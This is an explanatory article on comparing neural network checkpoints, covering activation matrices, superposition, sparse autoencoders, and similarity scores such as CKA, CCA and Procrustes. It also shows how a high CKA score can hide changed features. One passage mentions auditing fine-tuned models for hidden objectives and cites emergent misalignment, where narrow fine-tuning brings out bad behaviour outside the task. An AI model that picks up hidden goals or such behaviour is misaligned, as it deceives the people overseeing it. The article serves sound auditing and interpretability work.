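# Comparing neural network checkpoints: whole-representation similarity scores and feature matching

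## What is compared when two checkpoints are compared

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, over many thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training or in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a narrower purpose. Researchers compare checkpoints to find out what a network learns and when, and whether later training made unintended changes. The same methods can compare two layers of one network or two networks trained separately.

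Pythia-160M, a small open language model with public checkpoints from its whole training run, is a convenient example. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, examined seven of these checkpoints, from step 0, where the weights are still random, to step 143,000, where training ends. Here, step 1,000 is the early copy and step 143,000 is the late one. The early copy has been through less than 1% of training and predicts text badly. Its average loss (a penalty for poor predictions, measured in nats) is still above 5, against about 2.9 at the end. The late copy developed from the early one through further training, and the question is how much of the early copy remains in it.

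### From weights to activation matrices

Comparing weights entry by entry is of limited use, because two networks can differ in every weight and still compute the same function. Most work therefore compares the numbers the networks compute internally when given the same inputs. Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the previous layer and outputs another list. The numbers in a layer's output are its activations, and each position in the list is a neuron.

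The comparison starts from a probe set, a fixed collection of inputs that both checkpoints process. For each checkpoint and layer, the experimenter records the activations in an activation matrix $X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}$, with one row for each of the $n$ inputs and one column for each of the $d$ neurons. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) construct one for every checkpoint and layer they study in a small vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Their layers are 192 neurons wide and their larger test set has 50,000 images, so each matrix for that set is 50,000 by 192. In a language model, a row usually stands for one position in a text, and Stecher and colleagues use 20,000 positions.

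A comparison can detect only differences that appear on the probe set. If the set contains no Korean text, a neuron that responds only to Korean has a constant column of activations at both checkpoints, so the comparison cannot detect a change in that neuron.

Rows line up by construction, since row 7 is the same input in both matrices. The columns are where the trouble starts.

### Why the columns do not line up

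Consider a layer that computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} a_j\, \sigma(w_j^{\top} x + b_j),$$

where neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$, outgoing weights $a_j$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swap neurons 3 and 17, weights and all, and the sum comes out the same because addition does not care about order. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out this permutation symmetry along with a second one. If $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some positive number, divide its outgoing weights by the same number, and again change nothing downstream. The neuron's column in the activation matrix is now on a different scale.

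Neuron 17 in one network has no particular relationship to neuron 17 in a network trained from a different random start. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starts and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then looked for each neuron's best counterpart anywhere in the same layer of another network. In the first layer, some neurons had counterparts with correlations close to 1, while for others the best correlation was only about 0.3. Reordering the columns therefore recovers a lot of agreement that comparing neurons by position misses, but no single neuron in the other network matches some neurons well.

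In parts of a transformer even the idea of a column is shaky. The residual stream is the running vector to which each block of a transformer adds its output, and its coordinates have no special status. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain the point with word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: multiply them by any invertible matrix, put the inverse into the weights that follow, and the result is an identical model with completely different coordinates. A property of the input has no reason to sit on one coordinate rather than spread over all of them. ("Neuron" is a loose word for such a coordinate, and Elhage and colleagues mostly avoid it there.)

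The problem is milder for two checkpoints from one run. Column 17 at step 143,000 descends from column 17 at step 1,000, so the shared index carries some information. But the training objective rewards good predictions and has no term that keeps a given property in the same column, direction, or even layer. Testing whether properties move requires identifying them first, and neurons turn out to be bad units for that.

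### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not humans have a name for it. This definition is looser than ideal. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and used a slightly circular one, in which features are properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They did not want to tie features to human concepts, because a network that predicts protein structure may well represent a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed yet.

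Neurons often respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention one in a vision model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, a single neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

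The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. It assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. In symbols, $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the feature strengths, $y$ lists the activations, and $A$ has more columns than rows.

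A made-up layer with two neurons and three features shows how this can work. Let the feature directions be $(1, 0)$ for cats, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for cars and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for printed text, which are equally spaced. The second neuron goes up for cars and down for text, so it is polysemantic. When the input contains only a cat, the activations are $(1, 0)$. Their dot product with each feature's direction is 1 for cats and $-0.5$ for both cars and text, and setting negative values to zero gives exactly the right answer. With a cat and a car in the same picture, the activations are $(0.5, 0.87)$, and both features read 0.5 where they should read 1. With all three present, the directions sum to zero, so both activations are zero.

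Superposition causes little interference as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at any one time. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were frequently active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

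The arrangement is not unique, so two networks can represent the same features with neurons that respond differently. Rotating the three arrows in the two-neuron layer by a quarter turn leaves the same three features equally readable, but the first neuron now goes up for text and ignores cats. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, produced the same effect by training pairs of toy networks on 64 artificial features, changing only the random start. With 32 neurons, both networks in a pair represented nearly all 64 features, but almost every neuron had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. The networks were tiny and the experimenters designed the features, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does in a large model.

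### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features are directions and neurons mix them, someone has to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A common version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used on GPT-2 and GPT-4, comes down to

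$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $x$ is one row of the activation matrix. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and multiplies by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which gives one number for each of the SAE's units, called latents. There are usually many more latents than neurons. The TopK rule then keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its latent's vector, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared difference $\mathcal{L}$ between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The decoder columns together are called the dictionary.

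In the cats and cars example above, an ideal SAE would have three latents whose decoder columns are the three arrows. Given the input $(1, 0)$ and $k = 1$, it would keep the cat latent at strength 1 and return $(1, 0)$.

Two activations are not generally enough to determine three unknown strengths, but they can be enough if the sparsity rule ensures that only one or two of the strengths are above zero. Earlier SAEs, such as those of Bricken and colleagues, encouraged sparsity with a penalty on the total activation of the latents. This penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, which is one reason Gao and colleagues give for fixing $k$ directly. The number of latents varies widely between SAEs. Järve and colleagues use 960 latents for their 192 neurons, Stecher and colleagues use 64 latents per neuron and keep 32 active, and the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4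 has 16 million.

None of this guarantees that the latents are the network's own features. Training rewards reconstruction, and Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space, without capturing any structure in the activations. Real reconstructions also lose information. When they replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of their largest SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents stop activating altogether, and 7% did in that largest SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts also learn partly different dictionaries. It is safer to treat a latent as a candidate feature, as Järve and colleagues do.

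### When a latent fires and what it adds

A latent has an activation profile and a decoder direction, which are easy to confuse. The activation profile lists the latent's activation on each input in the probe set, so it shows when the latent fires. The decoder direction is the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

The profile has one value for each probe input, so one can compare profiles between any two networks that processed the same inputs, whatever their widths. A decoder direction, however, is expressed in the coordinates of one layer. After the quarter turn in the two-neuron layer, the cat latent would have exactly the same profile, but its decoder direction would be at right angles to the old one. Comparing raw directions therefore means very little between separately trained networks, though it is informative within one training run if the coordinates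 have changed little.

Stecher and colleagues trained a separate SAE at each Pythia checkpoint, linked latents across checkpoints by the correlation of their profiles, and selected about 50 that persisted through most of training. At step 1,000, the profiles of these latents already correlated highly with their final profiles, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to their final directions. The comparison somewhat favors profiles, because Stecher and colleagues selected the latents for stable profiles, and part of the drift in direction may come from training the SAEs separately. Still, someone who searched the late checkpoint for the early directions would have found almost none of them and might have wrongly concluded that the early features had died.

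Features can also change layers, so comparing layer 5 at an early checkpoint only with layer 5 at a late one would miss a feature that had moved. Järve and colleagues use "migration" to mean a shift during training in the layer where a feature is most detectable. In their vision transformer, features moved mostly towards earlier layers and mostly early in training. Where migration was strongest, it averaged about two and a half layers. They trained only one network per dataset, so it is unknown how well these distances generalize to other runs.

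### Two questions about one pair of checkpoints

Given early and late copies of a network and a probe set, one can measure how similar the two activation spaces are or identify which features the copies share. Similarity scores such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) summarize the whole pair of activation matrices in one number, without needing an SAE or any notion of a feature. Identifying shared features requires extracting candidates from both copies and deciding which ones correspond. The result is a list of features that persisted, appeared or disappeared.

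Someone who studies learning often needs a feature-by-feature list. Stecher and colleagues count 2,408 active latents in the four layers they examined of the fully trained Pythia-160M. Neither the late checkpoint alone nor a single score comparing it with an early one can show which of these latents have existed since step 1,000 and which appeared much later.

Auditors of fine-tuned models have a more practical reason to compare checkpoints. They look for hidden objectives or for bad behaviour too rare to show up in ordinary testing, and *Diff Mining* (2026) argues that this is a reason to examine the change between two models rather than one model in isolation. The early checkpoint is then the model before fine-tuning, and the late one is the model after it. Comparing features recovered from the two is one form of model diffing. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites emergent misalignment, where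 fine-tuning on a narrow task brings out bad behaviour well outside that task, as one of the changes that such comparisons have exposed. An auditor cannot tell from a 98% similarity score between the two activation spaces whether the remaining difference reflects a new tone of voice or a new goal.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) is a typical attempt at the second question. It fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks, and uses an SAE trained on the original model to identify the latents that fine-tuning disturbed. Its argument is that any change in a latent's output must come from the model, because the SAE stays fixed. This is true of the activations but less clear for the features, since a fixed SAE measures each feature along its old direction. Järve and colleagues warn that a weak response may mean that the feature has gone,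 or only that it has rotated or split. The problem becomes severe over a long stretch of training. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE trained on the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M failed to reconstruct activations from the early ones.

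## How whole-representation similarity scores work

Similarity scores don't use a dictionary, so they avoid the problem of an SAE that fits one checkpoint but fails on another. The most popular score is linear CKA, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks. Statisticians had known the same quantity as the RV coefficient since the 1970s.

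### Linear CKA, step by step

Let $X$ have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, and let $Y$ have $n$ rows and $d'$ columns. The first step is to centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its mean over the probe set. Without this step, a large constant offset in the activations would make all inputs look alike in both networks and push the score up for no good reason. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F} .$$

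Each entry of the matrix $X^{\top}Y$ is the dot product of the columns for two neurons, one from each network, which equals their covariance multiplied by $n-1$. The symbol $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ denotes the sum of the squared entries, so the numerator doesn't depend on the entries' positions or signs. The denominator uses the same kind of dot products within each network and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

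The two-neuron layer for cats, cars and text is small enough to work through. Take three inputs, each containing one of the three things, and compare the layer with its copy after a quarter turn:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 0.87 \\ -0.5 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -0.87 & -0.5 \\ 0.87 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^{\top}Y = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

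The columns already have mean zero. The zeros on the diagonal of $X^{\top}Y$ mean that each neuron is uncorrelated with the neuron in the same position in the copy, so comparing neurons by position would show no similarity. But the squared entries of $X^{\top}Y$ add up to 4.5. Both $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ have 1.5 twice on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the denominator is also 4.5 and the score is 1.

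There is another way to read the same number. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ is a table with one row and one column per input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, a measure of how similar the inputs are in that network. In the example, this table has 1 on the diagonal and $-0.5$ everywhere else, both before and after the quarter turn. Kornblith and colleagues use the identity

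$$\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(XX^{\top}YY^{\top}\big) = \sum_{i,j} (XX^{\top})_{ij}\,(YY^{\top})_{ij},$$

so linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written out as one long vector. The score is high when inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other.

The two layers may have different widths because both input-to-input tables are $n$ by $n$ regardless of width. The neuron-to-neuron version usually takes less computation. For the 50,000-by-192 matrices of Järve and colleagues, $X^{\top}X$ has about 37,000 entries and $XX^{\top}$ has 2.5 billion.

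The "kernel" in the name is the function that measures how similar two inputs are. The dot product is the linear kernel. Another option is the Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, where a small $\sigma$ emphasises near neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both kernels in most experiments, and the linear version became the default.

### RSA, canonical correlation and Procrustes

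Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where researchers needed to compare brain recordings that have no neurons in common. It also starts from input-to-input tables, but the usual entry is a dissimilarity based on correlation:

$$D^X_{ij} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(x_i, x_j), \qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X, Y) = \mathrm{corr}_{\mathrm{rank}}\big(\{D^X_{ij}\}_{i<j},\, \{D^Y_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big),$$

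where $x_i$ is the activation vector of input $i$. The outer correlation is often a rank correlation, so only the order of the dissimilarities matters. The choice of inner correlation has a less obvious effect. Correlating two activation vectors involves subtracting each vector's mean over the neurons, and that mean changes when the space rotates. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, name this sensitivity to rotation as the main practical difference from CKA. It disappears if one uses Euclidean distances instead, so "RSA" is really the name of a family.

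Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the columns. It looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continues until it runs out of dimensions in the narrower matrix, here $X$. This gives $d$ correlations $\rho_1 \geq \rho_2 \geq \dots \geq \rho_d$, and a common summary is the mean of their squares,

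$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\rho_i^2 = \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert Q_Y^{\top} Q_X \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where the columns of $Q_X$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the columns of $X$, and likewise for $Q_Y$. The right-hand side has the same form as the numerator of CKA, except that CCA first stretches or shrinks every direction to the same variance.

Activation spaces have many directions with almost no variance, and CCA counts an accidental match there as much as a match in a major direction. Researchers proposed two repairs. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first reduces each matrix to its largest principal components, keeping enough of them to explain, say, 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on what remains. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps everything but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

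$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j \lvert \langle h_i, x^{(j)} \rangle \rvert ,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum of neurons that CCA found in $X$ and $x^{(j)}$ is the column of neuron $j$. A weighted sum that has little to do with the actual neurons gets little weight.

Orthogonal Procrustes is a distance, so lower means more similar. It rotates one cloud of activation vectors (reflections are allowed too) until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left over:

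$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X, Y) = \min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert Y - XR \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_* .$$

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values. Researchers usually divide each centred matrix by its Frobenius norm before computing the distance, which then lies between 0 and 2. If the layers differ in width, one can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros.

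### What each score ignores

All of these scores stay the same when neurons are reordered, so the columns of the two representations don't need to line up. The scores differ in which other differences they ignore, so choosing a score means choosing a definition of "the same". The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) points out that no definition suits every case. For example, rotation is harmless in most layers, but if the axes of a word embedding have fixed meanings, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", rotation would destroy those meanings.

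| Score | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Weight on each direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | matters | its variance, so large directions dominate |
| RSA with correlations | matters | ignored | matters | no explicit weights; widely spread directions affect the table most |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored | equal |
| SVCCA | ignored | ignored | ignored if the same components survive the cut | equal for the components kept, zero for the rest |
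| PWCCA | can matter | ignored | can matter | its overlap with the neurons of one network |
| Procrustes, normalised | ignored | ignored | matters | its standard deviation, which puts it between CCA and CKA |

The weighting in CKA is easiest to see in terms of principal components. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance that the $i$-th component of $X$ explains and $\mu_j$ the variance that the $j$-th component of $Y$ explains. Let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation between these two components over the probe inputs, which is the dot product of their patterns once each is scaled to length 1. Then

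$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}^2\, \lambda_i\, \mu_j}{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i^2 \; \sum_j \mu_j^2\big)^{1/2}} .$$

Setting every $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ in the numerator to 1 and dividing by $d$ instead of the denominator gives CCA.

The argument for having CCA ignore invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues raised two objections. First, gradient descent learns fastest along directions of large variance, so stretching a direction affects what a network learns, and networks trained from different random starts end up with similar large principal components. Second, they proved that if a score ignores all invertible linear maps and the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, the score is the same for every full-rank activation matrix. With that many neurons and full rank, a weighted sum of neurons can reproduce any pattern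 over the inputs, so a perfect match always exists.

Their preferred compromise ignores only rotation and uniform scaling, so it does not cover the harmless rescaling of single neurons in a ReLU layer. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, applied such rescalings to three pretrained image classifiers and compared the penultimate layers before and after, using 25,000 images. The networks were functionally identical, but none of the eight similarity measures that returned a value gave exactly the score it assigns to identical networks. Armenta notes that plain CCA and PWCCA would have. PWCCA's weights can shift under a linear map, but when one matrix is an exact linear map of the other, all the correlations are 1 and the weights make no difference. However, the scores that pass this test also break down when inputs are scarce.

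### What the scores have found

These scores take little compute or setup because they don't require training a dictionary or setting a threshold for matching latents. For a run with 100 checkpoints and 12 layers, one can record the activations and then compute each comparison in the grid with a few matrix products.

Similarity scores have also revealed real structure. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, changing only the random initialization. For each layer of one copy, they picked the most similar layer of another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. The depths matched 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, which predicts one layer's neurons from the other's, and at most 15.1% with any method in the CCA family. Several researchers had previously concluded from CCA and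 from matching groups of neurons that separately trained networks have little in common in their middle layers.

The gap was much smaller in transformers trained for translation, where every score did reasonably well. These networks were also small by current standards, and layer matching is a test with a known answer. The scores are more interesting to use when the answer is not known in advance. Kornblith and colleagues made their convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but going further reduced it. In the eightfold version, they used CKA, which needs no labels, to compare the network's layers with each other. More than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, suggesting they were redundant. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer. Its accuracy rose with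 depth in the shallower networks but stopped rising less than halfway through the deepest one.

Kornblith and colleagues also compared networks of different widths and found that wider ones were more similar to each other, with early layers converging first. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, had similar early layers, and both were much less similar to untrained networks. These findings all concern the arrangement of the whole space, which a similarity score measures well.

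### Too few inputs

Linear CKA is biased upward when neurons outnumber inputs. In a very wide layer, the activation vectors of unrelated inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries of $XX^{\top}$ are small compared with the diagonal entries, which are each input's dot product with itself. The same is true of $YY^{\top}$. Both matrices are therefore nearly diagonal, and their cosine similarity is close to 1 whether or not the networks' representations are similar.

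For two matrices of independent random numbers with widths $d$ and $d'$, Murphy and colleagues quote the approximation

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d\,d'}{\sqrt{\big(d^2 + (n+1)d\big)\big(d'^2 + (n+1)d'\big)}} ,$$

which reduces to $d/(d+n+1)$ when the widths are equal. With 192 neurons and 50,000 inputs, pure noise scores 0.004. With 4,096 neurons and 500 inputs, it scores 0.89. Someone comparing two versions of a language model on a few hundred prompts, with one activation vector per prompt, is in the second situation.

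The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. Write $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ with zeros on the diagonal, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, give the unbiased estimator as

$$H(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K \mathbf{1}\;\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde L \mathbf{1}}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}\tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}\right].$$

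The trace sums the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two terms replace the centring step. Debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. It is close to zero for unrelated matrices and can be negative.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare brain recordings of people looking at 720 images with the layers of two image classifiers. They then repeated the comparison with the brain data shuffled, so that each recording was paired with the wrong image. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer in both cases and was only slightly higher with the correct pairing. For magnetic recordings (MEG), shuffling made no difference. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly paired scans, but it found no similarity for MEG. Because layer width alone can produce a trend in ordinary CKA, a rise across layers of different widths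 may not reflect greater similarity.

Papers often do not make clear which version of CKA they used. Cloos and colleagues needed 12 names for the CKA variants they found in five public code repositories. The variants differ in kernel, estimator and final transformation. They gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets, and there is no simple way to convert one score to another. A CKA score of 0.9 means little unless the reader also knows the variant, the number of inputs and the layer widths.

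### How well the scores track behaviour

A low score, even when computed correctly, does not necessarily mean that two networks behave differently. Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey that two networks can give the same outputs even when their activations are very different. If the outputs differ, however, the activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

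In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested similarity scores against two requirements. A good score should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do and largely insensitive to other changes. They worked mainly with BERT, a 2018 language model whose base version has 12 layers.

The second requirement was tested on copies of BERT that differed in their random initialization. According to PWCCA, layer 7 in one copy was further from layer 7 in the other than from any other layer in its own network, so random initialization affected the score more than large differences in depth did. CKA could distinguish layer 7 in the other copy from layers 4 and 10 in the same copy. Procrustes could do so only for layers four or five steps apart.

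For the first requirement, they took the last layer of BERT and deleted its principal components, starting from the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a linear classifier to recover the sentiment of a sentence from what remained. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the distance between two random starts. Here the ranking was reversed:

| Score | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Fall in sentiment accuracy by then |
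|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 80% to 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 80% to 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 80% to 63% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so more than half of the usable information about sentiment was lost before the difference measured by CKA exceeded the difference between random starts. CKA's variance weighting causes this insensitivity.

Ding and colleagues then made the comparison more systematic. In each test, they took a collection of networks or layers, chose the most accurate one as a reference, and measured how well distance from the reference predicted the gap in accuracy. They used a single rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect, to cover both requirements.

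| What varies | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer | Matching questions to answers | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and components deleted | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
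| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The test with misleading word overlap is the most relevant to fine-tuned checkpoints. It uses 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies did about equally well on ordinary sentences. On pairs such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge", which share all their words but do not follow from each other, accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The scores predicted these differences moderately well, even though they were computed only from activations on ordinary sentences. So some of the variation between random starts that looked like noise in the layer test was real. The results in the last two rows are much weaker. Ding and colleagues published them as a challenge for future measures, and suggest that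 accuracy may have varied less among those networks.

A few tests on one family of models are not enough to show which score is best. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark, with 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets covering language, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The others use groups of networks trained in ways that should make them differ, for example with random labels for some, or assume that neighbouring layers are more alike than distant ones. Linear CKA came first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was in the top half for all three. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out. The best measure for images was the rarely used Jaccard similarity, which checks how many nearest neighbours each input has in common in the two networks.

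One of the six tests comes close to measuring whether a score detects differences in the features networks use. The experimenters added an artificial cue to the training data that indicated the correct label. They made the cue more reliable for some groups of networks than for others, so some networks learned to depend on it and others did not. A useful score should be higher for networks from the same group than for networks from different groups. For ResNet18, an image classifier, CKA separated the groups perfectly (1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect). For BERT on sentiment, CKA reached 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures reached 0.64. The same score can therefore detect a change in the features a network uses in one setting and largely miss it in another.

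A small preprocessing step can change how well a measure performs. The benchmark treats Procrustes with and without division by the Frobenius norm as two measures. In separating BERT models that had learned from correct labels from those that had learned from random ones, the normalised version scored 0.49 and the unnormalised one 0.86. For a graph network, the normalised version had the higher correlation with differences in predictions, at 0.63 compared with $-0.18$. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure for the task and justify the choice. Apart from the test on layer distance, their results concern only the last hidden layer of classifiers, so they are a weak guide to the middle layers of a language model.

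### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's activations. Cut network $f$ after layer $i$ and network $g$ after layer $j$, and connect the first part of $f$ to the second part of $g$ through a small trainable map $T$:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\leq i}(x))\big), \qquad T(a) = Wa + b .$$

Both networks stay frozen and only $T$ is trained. If the combined network is about as accurate as $g$, then the activations of $f$ contain the information that the later layers of $g$ use, in a form that a linear map and an offset can convert. Like CCA, stitching disregards invertible linear maps. Unlike CCA, it weights directions by their effect on the output, so whether a direction counts depends on whether the later layers use it, not on its variance. Stitching requires a training run for every pair of layers.

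Early stitching experiments suggested that independently trained networks are largely interchangeable inside, but more recent work casts doubt on this. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) starts from a 2025 finding by Smith and colleagues that networks trained to rely on different visual cues can still be stitched together successfully. For example, $f$ might recognise birds by a coloured patch that the experimenters added to the pictures, while $g$ recognises them by shape. Both cues occur with the label "bird", so $T$ can learn to convert the patch signal into the shape signal. Accuracy then stays high even though the two networks use different features.

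Their correction changes the images used to train $T$. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until $f$'s activations at the cut nearly match those for the original. The new image keeps what $f$ responds to but can otherwise differ from the original. They then train $T$ to reproduce $g$'s behaviour on these images and test the combined network on normal ones. If $g$ relies on something that $f$ does not respond to, $g$ reacts differently to the new images, $T$ learns a poor translation, and the measured similarity drops. This procedure gave lower similarity than ordinary stitching for networks that relied on different cues, and for pairs in which only one network had been adversarially trained to resist small malicious changes in its input. The experiments used a single architecture, ResNet-18, and image sets with ten classes.

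## How a high similarity score can hide changed features

Linear CKA can stay close to 1 while almost every feature in a layer changes, mainly because it weights each direction by its variance.

### From variances to a score

Suppose a layer at the early checkpoint represents $m$ features whose activation profiles are uncorrelated over the probe set and whose directions in activation space are perpendicular. The features are then principal components of the activation matrix. Feature $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, and $u_i$ is its profile, centred and scaled to length 1.

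By the late checkpoint, training has kept some of these features, the set $K$, and replaced the others with new ones. Each new feature has the same variance as the one it replaced, but its profile is uncorrelated with all the old profiles and with the other new ones. If $v_j$ is the profile of feature $j$ at the late checkpoint, the numerator of linear CKA is proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \lambda_j \langle u_i, v_j \rangle^2 .$$

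A kept feature has $v_i = u_i$, so it contributes $\lambda_i^2$. All the other dot products are zero. The two checkpoints have the same list of variances, so the denominator is the sum of $\lambda_i^2$ over all the features, and

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i} \lambda_i^2} .$$

Procrustes also has a similarity form, $\lVert X^{\top}Y \rVert_* / (\lVert X \rVert_F \lVert Y \rVert_F)$, which runs from 0 to 1. Here the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are proportional to $\lambda_i$ for the kept features and zero for the rest, so the similarity is $\sum_{i \in K} \lambda_i / \sum_i \lambda_i$. CCA ignores the variances, so its mean correlation is the fraction of features kept.

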